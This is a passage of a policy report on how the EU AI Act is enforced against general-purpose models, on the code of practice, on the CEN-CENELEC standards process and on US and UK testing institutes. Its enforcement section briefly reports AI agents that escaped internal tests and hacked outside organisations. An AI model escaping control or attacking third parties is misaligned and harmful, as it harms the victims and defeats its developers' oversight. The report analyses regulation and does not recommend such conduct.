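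Such checks need staff who can read a technical file and test a model. The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That unit mainly tests general-purpose models, so its size is only a rough guide to the resources for supervising hiring tools. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. National authorities will have to compete with AI companies for many of the same specialists.

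Practice will also vary between countries. Cyprus has given all the work to one commissioner, while Ireland has divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Denmark uses three authorities for the bans alone, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. Specialist bodies know their industries better, but an applicant who suspects discrimination may not know which one to approach, and two bodies may interpret the same rule differently.

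A lenient authority in one country does not fully protect a company, because another country can investigate the same tool and its order can be extended across the EU. People in a country without a working authority are still worse off, since they have nobody nearby to complain to. The Omnibus may have made this worse. All 27 countries have named bodies to protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, which can see a company's documents. But the amended Article 77 requires these bodies to get the documents through the market surveillance authority, which six countries had not yet named in June.

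## How the EU supervises general-purpose models

Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. These developers have had legal duties since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to fine them since August 2026. The duties apply to most of the companies whose models UK AISI and CAISI test, so EU supervision is the best case for comparing binding rules with voluntary testing.

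### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 operations. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a smaller, more efficient version of such a model also counts.

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under European Union's *Article 51*, a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, because for most language models

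training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With twice as many parameters it would need 1.8 × 10^25. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be months before release.

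The developer can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. For example, if a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turns out worse at coding, biology and planning than models released two years earlier, it could send the Commission those results. Evidence of good safeguards would support a different argument, that the company controls a dangerous ability well. Article 52 treats such exemptions as exceptional.

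A model trained with relatively little compute can also be dangerous, for example if it gained much of its ability through distillation from a stronger model. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

### What developers must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

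Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This extension matters less every month because developers have replaced most of their leading models since August 2025.

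The AI Act does not specify how to assess a systemic risk or how much of it is acceptable. The 2025 Code of Practice is meant to explain how to assess these risks, but it largely leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed independent experts, mostly academics, to chair four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among them. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, researchers, civil society groups and member states, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. The chairs published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025 and revised each after comments. They finished it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

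The code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for the technical documentation. Under the Copyright chapter, companies promise to respect websites' machine-readable refusals when collecting training data, reduce the chance that a model reproduces protected works, and give rightsholders a way to complain. These two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

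### The safety chapter, applied to hacking

Suppose a developer that has signed the code is training a model that may be very good at hacking. The developer first needs a safety framework that describes how it will assess risks, what level of risk it accepts, which safeguards it will use and who is responsible. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It must also forecast when its models will become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

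Next, the company identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, but has more freedom to decide whether they qualify. For cyberattacks, it must work out how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang with little expertise using the model to break into a hospital's network.

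The company then tests the model on tasks that resemble the scenario. The tests must bring out the model's full abilities, so a weak agent or a low budget could make them invalid. The code suggests that 20 business days are usually enough for the evaluators. The company combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares these results with the tiers defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must add a safety margin. Suppose the company decides that a model needs special safeguards once it completes 50 of 100 simulated attacks, and sets a margin of ten. The safeguards then become necessary at 40, so a model that completes 44 needs them. The margin is useful here because the standard error is about five points, and the model's true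 success rate could easily be above 50%. But the code doesn't set the threshold or the size of the margin, so another developer could choose a threshold of 80 and a margin of five.

The company might respond by blocking requests for attack code, monitoring suspicious accounts and giving network defenders access first. It would then test whether attackers can get around these measures. It also has to protect the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not go ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model it has already released.

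Before release, the company writes a model report that explains its tests, safeguards and reasons for proceeding. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or unless it has looked properly for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could become common, because few organisations can test the most advanced models.

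A developer must send the AI Office the report by the day it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The release does not need the AI Office's approval, so a developer could launch a model in Europe on the day the AI Office first reads about its hacking ability. Under the voluntary American scheme, the government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before release.

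After release, the company must report serious incidents within deadlines that run from the moment it learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

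These categories are much broader than California's. A Californian official found that OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but the code lists a cyberattack as an example of what to report within five days.

### Who has signed, and who has not

The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It included no Chinese developers. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models had signed by summer 2026. In August 2026 the Commission announced more than 180 signatories to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

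Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies may sign part of the code, but a company that opts out of a chapter can't use it to show compliance on that subject. So xAI must still obey the copyright rules and show by other means that it does.

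Meta refused to sign at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was still the most prominent refuser in May 2026, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### What a signature is worth

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the legal duties behind it either way. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code and promises them "increased trust". Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and must give more detailed answers. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these companies compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, so Meta can decline to sign but will probably still have to address each of the code's measures.

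When it published the code, the European Commission said that in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

The AI Omnibus has since changed the code's legal footing by rewriting Article 56(6):

| | Original text (2024) | Amended text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a code is adequate | The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents member states | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
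| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Formal approval | The Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU, after a committee of member states had voted | No such power |

Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" changes little, because the Act already defined the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The Board's role has changed more, since it used to make the assessment jointly and now only advises.

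The Commission has also lost its power to approve a code and give it general validity. The Act never defined that term, but general validity could have given a code more authority over companies that had not signed it. The Commission does not appear to have used the power for the 2025 code, which it endorsed through an assessment instead. It now has fewer ways to strengthen a voluntary code, though it may still write common rules under *Article 56* of the Act if it finds a code inadequate.

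Since the amendment, the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving a code, but Article 55 still requires providers that do not follow an "approved" code to prove compliance in another way. The Commission will presumably treat a favourable assessment as approval. A company in a dispute could argue otherwise, but it would gain little because it would still have to show that it met the underlying duties.

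### From a question to a ban

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had three main powers over model developers. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that material is not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

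*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it for an evaluation, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests and learn what the Commission is looking for. The AI Office would therefore not have to accept the limits that kept UK AISI from seeing some OpenAI models' full reasoning.

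The experts must be independent of the company. To check this, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude some of the best-qualified testers, since developers hire many of them.

Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can stop a model from going on sale if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it makes an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent of the US order that took Fable 5 offline. The main difference is that the Commission needs an apparent breach of a published law, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, although a challenge may take longer than the model's commercial life.

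Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, Christoph calculates. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 as passed in 2024 applies the same 3% limit to those refusals as to other breaches. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also notes that the Commission can fine a company for a refusal alone.

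These powers work less well on models with published weights, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because an order to the company would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### The first requests

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which companies discuss their methods with officials. It expects to continue these talks and to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The talks had mixed results. In March 2026 an AI Office official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*.

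On 24 August the AI Office formally asked model developers for information for the first time. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a document titled "Simple request for information" that was more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The fullest account comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

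- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing the model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen did not name any company and said some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

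If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine. The requests may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The Commission's tone then hardened on 11 September, when a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise that power publicly over specific incidents.

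In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October match those from August, so these may be the same requests. "Investigating" may therefore overstate how far the AI Office had got.

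As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced formal proceedings, a model evaluation, an order or a fine. This is not unusually slow compared with its enforcement of the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against the social network X within months of those rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

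Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The models escaped during internal tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. On a strict reading, the rules could therefore fail to cover internal testing, the most dangerous stage of a model's lifecycle.

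The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. One of the two OpenAI models was, according to Stan, the company's flagship, Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July. The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that is already on sale, even if the company is testing it internally.

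The reply is weaker for a model that a company never sells in Europe. A developer could keep its most capable model for internal research, and the model might still escape and attack a European hospital. The Act was written mainly as a law about products, so a court may hesitate to apply it to such a model.

The incidents also tested how quickly the EU learns of such events. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification arrived after the blog post, or if it never reached Parliament.

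### Thirty-six people

The AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, including the power to fine, but it seems to have far fewer people to test models. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, while UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the figures are from different years and many of UK AISI's staff do research that no regulator would need.

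If a dozen developers each released four models with systemic risk a year, the unit would have 48 model reports to read, with nine months of one person's time available for each. That may be enough to read a report closely and question the company, but it would leave little time to repeat the tests. An investigation into one large developer could also occupy a third of the unit's staff for months.

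The Commission can draw on outside experts through its Scientific Panel and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who reports that a company skipped a test could save the unit weeks of work. Christoph still considers the office badly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

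### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) write in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the code has been at the centre of heated discussions. Some critics think it requires too little of companies because they set their own risk tiers. A developer under commercial pressure could set a tier just above what its next model can do. The developer would then satisfy the code, but the public would know only that the model had stayed below a limit the developer chose.

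The code sets no numerical limits because, according to its preamble, the best methods for keeping these models safe are still developing. Any number written in July 2025 would probably look odd now. A limit based on a hacking benchmark from that time might catch every new model, including harmless ones, or the benchmark's answers might have leaked. The code instead requires companies to justify their risk tiers to the AI Office, which can compare them with those of other developers.

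Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a lenient one. In the EU, Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The AI Office could therefore tell a company that its tier of 80 successful attacks out of 100 is too high, and order stronger safeguards under Article 93.

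It is less certain that the AI Office would do so. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and a company with a lenient tier may be fully compliant. The AI Office would also need enough expertise to defend a stricter number in court. It could make this easier by publishing each year the range of tiers that companies use for each of the four risks, without naming the companies. A developer far outside the range would then be under pressure to justify its tier.

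Meta and xAI make the opposite criticism, that the code goes beyond the law. They have a point about some details. For example, Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model, but only the code normally requires outside evaluators. The drafters can reply that the code is voluntary and that Article 56 calls for it to contain detailed procedures for managing systemic risks. A company that thinks outside evaluation is unnecessary can refuse to sign and show that its own tests are good enough.

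That reply would be stronger if companies could refuse to sign without consequences, but non-signatories face more questions. If officials judge their answers against the code, its extra requirements will gradually become the normal way to comply. This is probably good for outside evaluation, since a company has obvious reasons to go easy on its own model. But the Commission should be ready to accept a different method that works equally well, and Meta is the obvious test case.

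## Who writes the standards and who can challenge them

Meta could refuse to sign the code of practice and take its case to the Commission. Job applicants, patients and borrowers have fewer ways to object to the codes and standards for the AI systems that affect them. Their influence depends on who helps write these documents, who can read them, who can object and who reviews the result.

| | EU harmonised standard | NIST guidance | Institute's test of a model |
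|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint, and four EU-funded groups without a vote | NIST staff, after public comments | Institute staff, other agencies and usually the developer |
| Who can read it | Anyone during the public enquiry, and again once the Commission cites it | Anyone, in draft and final form | The government and the developer; the public if the institute publishes |
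| Who can object | Anyone during the enquiry; later, member states and the European Parliament | Anyone, but NIST need not reply | The developer, informally |
| Who reviews the result | The Commission, and sometimes the courts | NIST | Usually nobody outside government |

### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards. The best outside count comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group searched LinkedIn for people whose profiles mentioned the committee. It then added people whose colleagues had described them as members, and a few more from sources such as conference programmes.

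The search found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% together). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies, but most of those companies had one expert each, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The list was incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be as low as 39%, if all 57 missing people came from outside business, or as high as 68%, if they all came from business. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants have a reason to advertise their membership because they sell their expertise.

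In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority. A year later it cited a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or who counted as independent. The disagreement may be largely about how to classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of 143 people had called themselves independent, industry's share would have been 38%.

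CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have responded directly to the group's figures. In a reply attached to the Commission's, they pointed to the committee's website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said these went beyond what was customary. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, accepted that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits.

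Votes and working time probably matter more than the number of experts. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the body of every country where it has a branch. The four EU-funded groups representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests have no vote. Two of the 89 members of Britain's national committee on AI came from civil society. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same manager.

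Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. This gave Microsoft influence over the discussion but not control of three votes, because each head of delegation had to present the position their national committee had agreed on.

The big technology companies have also lost at least one important argument. According to an expert on the committee, they pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. The committee instead wrote EN 18286, in a working group that the small-business organisation leads. The dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year, and some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies wanted the delay. Their suspicion is hard to prove, because a company that sincerely preferred the international standard would have behaved similarly.

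### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make the committee's minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and sent the Commission 13 questions. One concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that this statement was difficult to reconcile with recent court rulings.

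In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials were observing the committee. About a dozen officials had reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also decided to assess the finished AI standards itself, although it has often used outside consultants for other products.

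The Commission conceded much less on transparency. It said it held no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude the companies that make AI systems, which have much of the necessary expertise. This is a good reason not to exclude people, but a weak reason not to make them name their employer. Scientific journals ask authors to disclose their funding and still publish their work. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and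 CENELEC's business model.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their work was meaningful. Anjinho still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

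The Ombudsman cleared the Commission but could not rule on the committee, because it has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to adopt the suggestions. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore got a much fuller account of how the Commission checks standards, but not the list of names it had asked for.

### Two court rulings

A dispute over crushed stone did much to establish the Commission's duty to check the standards closely. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The building cracked, and the builder sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, even though a private organisation had written it.

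In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law (*James Elliott*, C-613/14). The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the drafting process, including what it called "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

The ruling gives people affected by AI a possible route to court. Suppose a rejected job applicant sues the company that made the hiring tool, and the company defends itself by citing a harmonised standard on bias. If the two sides disagree about what a clause means, the national court can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer will apply across the EU. But the Irish case concerned the meaning of a standard, so it did not settle whether judges could strike down a clause because it protected people too little.

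In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toys, because they were part of EU law and people need to be able to find out what the law is (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P). The public normally had to buy the standards, and the Commission had refused to give copies to two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know.

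The same reasoning should let anyone ask the Commission for EN 18286, which it cited in October 2026. That reasoning probably does not apply to the unfinished standards. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes fall outside the ruling because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* treats the matter as less settled, because the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

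An objection is most useful before the text is final. The public enquiry helps, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people can comment without belonging to a national standards body. But they see only the draft. If the committee considered a stricter test for bias and dropped it because companies objected to the cost, commenters may never learn that it had been considered.

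After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Members of the public have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object, or find a court case in which the standard matters.

### Whether engineers should decide what is fair

EU product law is supposed to leave political decisions to legislators and technical ones to standards committees. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) gives the example of a law on boats that sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so engineers only have to work out how to measure and reduce the noise. The AI Act instead requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves standards committees much more to decide.

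Credit rating shows why this is difficult. Suppose a lender uses an AI tool to assess two groups of 1,000 people. The tool approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved among them | 720 | 540 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved among them | 40 | 80 |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5.3% | 12.9% |

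The tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. Another is that approved borrowers in both groups should be equally likely to repay, and here they are not. The lender could equalise the default rates by being stricter with group B, but it would then turn down more people in that group who would have repaid. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the tool approves some people who default, it cannot satisfy both definitions.

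An engineer can calculate all of these numbers, but choosing between the definitions, or deciding how large a gap is acceptable, means deciding who should bear the consequences of the tool's mistakes. Galvagna argues that standards bodies lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to settle questions like this.

Defenders of the system reply that legislators have already set the essential requirements. They have, but a word like "appropriate" leaves most of the decision open. Defenders argue more convincingly that keeping engineers out would not return the decision to Parliament. If no standard sets a limit, each company chooses its own, as Galvagna also recognises. A committee with a few trade unionists and consumer advocates is probably better than a lender deciding alone.

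They also point to the Commission's review, whose checklist requires tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. But under the checklist, committees should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, and setting a maximum gap between groups would do that, so a committee that follows it has a good reason to leave the limit out. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements, so its review is better suited to catching a clause that contradicts the Act than to supplying a missing limit.

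Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could carry out every step in a standard for detecting and correcting bias, "and then the harm may still be there".

The Commission also argues that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise. This is convincing for questions of measurement, such as how to estimate error rates for a small minority or test for ethnic bias when nobody has recorded ethnicity. But it does not justify letting the same people decide how much bias is acceptable, especially when their employers would have to pay to reduce it.

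JTC 21 could sensibly write the test methods while public authorities set the limits. Galvagna proposed that the Commission use common specifications, its own fallback rules, for questions of rights that the standards leave open. A public benchmarking institute could take up other questions. The Commission would have to set limits separately for each use, because a gap that is tolerable in a film recommendation may be unacceptable in a loan decision. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

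### How independent the institutes are

Companies do not decide what UK AISI or CAISI reports about their models, but a developer that dislikes one report can offer less early access next time. Testers may soften their wording to protect the relationship, even if the developer makes no threat.

Agreements between institutes and developers can also restrict what the institutes publish about their tests, and these agreements appear to be mostly private. When an institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the results were reassuring, the agreement prevented publication, or the work was unfinished.

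Companies also help write some of the tests. In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through its partnership with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. That does not make the benchmark biased, but if JTC 21's experts should declare their interests, so should the benchmark's developers.

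Ministers have more direct control. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been part of its founding plans. The American institute has changed its name twice under the Trump administration, and its staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office. Neither government needed a legislative vote to make these changes.

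The American institute has also lacked stable leadership. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily replaced him. A temporary head who also runs the parent agency is poorly placed to defend the institute's independence, though the resignation alone is not evidence of political pressure.

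The most serious allegation is that administration officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. Hsiao (2026) reported this on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relying on another outlet's anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal's report of such a pause makes the basic claim credible, but the instruction itself does not appear to be public.

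Any total halt ended within 37 days of Hsiao's article, when CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out. But publishing reports mainly on Chinese models could mislead readers even if every report is accurate.

Public comment is a useful safeguard for NIST's guidance. Anyone can read a draft and criticise it without paying a fee or joining a committee. But NIST does not plan to publish the comments on its benchmark guidance, and American agencies must answer significant comments when they make binding rules but not when they issue voluntary guidance.

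Comment periods do not apply to individual test results. When CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, DeepSeek had no formal way to dispute the finding.

The cyber testing under Executive Order 14409 has even fewer checks. The National Security Agency both helps to set the test and apparently decides which models have reached the threshold, so an error in the benchmark could carry through to the decision. A second agency could reduce this risk by repeating some tests, even if both agencies kept the tasks secret.

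For high-risk systems in the EU, JTC 21 writes the standard, the Commission checks it and national authorities mostly enforce the law. These roles are less separate for general-purpose models, because the AI Office organised the drafting of the code of practice and now investigates companies under the law the code supports. The main protections are that the code is public and that companies can challenge fines in court.

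### Industry influence, political control and secrecy

Industry capture, political control and secrecy have different causes, though critics of both models often treat them as one problem. Harmonised standards are more exposed to industry capture because companies employ many of the people who write them, and a weak clause can bring a presumption of conformity for years. Companies can pressure an institute by withholding access, but they cannot rewrite its findings.

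Institutes are more exposed to political control than Europe's standards process is. One minister can change an institute's priorities, while a European commissioner who wanted a weaker standard would have to persuade experts and national bodies from many countries. The commissioner could refuse to cite a standard but could not rewrite it. Europe has less protection from political pressure on general-purpose models, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based.

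Secrecy affects both models, but it is worse in the American pre-release scheme. Outsiders cannot see who argued for what in JTC 21, but they can read the finished standard. Companies that do not take part in the American scheme may never see even its procedure, which could shape their next release.

Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others. If CEN and CENELEC published every expert's employer, companies would still have as many seats. Reducing their share would take more money for other participants, and perhaps votes for the groups that represent consumers and workers. Publishing the American testing procedure would not stop a president from replacing the testers. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the institute to publish its main findings within a set time after a model's release, with the dangerous details removed. CAISI would still need developers'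 permission to test their closed models before release, unless Congress also gave it a legal right of access.

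## Speed, cost and certainty compared

Supporters of voluntary guidance usually say that it is quicker and cheaper than law, while supporters of law say that law gives companies certainty and changes what they do. The claim about speed is the easiest to check because the documents have dates.

### From request to usable text

| Text | Clock starts | Usable text | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Executive order, October 2023 | July 2024 | 270 days |
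| EU code of practice | AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | July 2025 | 343 days |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Act of Congress, around the end of 2020 | January 2023 | About 2 years |
| EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 | 38 months to adoption, 41 to citation |

NIST released the draft of its generative AI profile on 29 April 2024 (Miller, *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, 2024) and the final version on 26 July (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). NIST had a presidential deadline and did not need anyone else to vote on the profile.

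The code of practice took only 73 days longer, although it supports duties that carry fines. The AI Office appointed the chairs itself, and no national body had to approve the text. So EN 18286 has been slow more because standards are written in committee than because the law is binding.

Voluntary documents can also take a long time to finish. On the day NIST finished the profile, it released a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1. It later published a second draft, but 28 months after the first, no final version appears among the centre's announcements on NIST's website. The delay matters less than it would for a European standard, because testers can already use the drafts.

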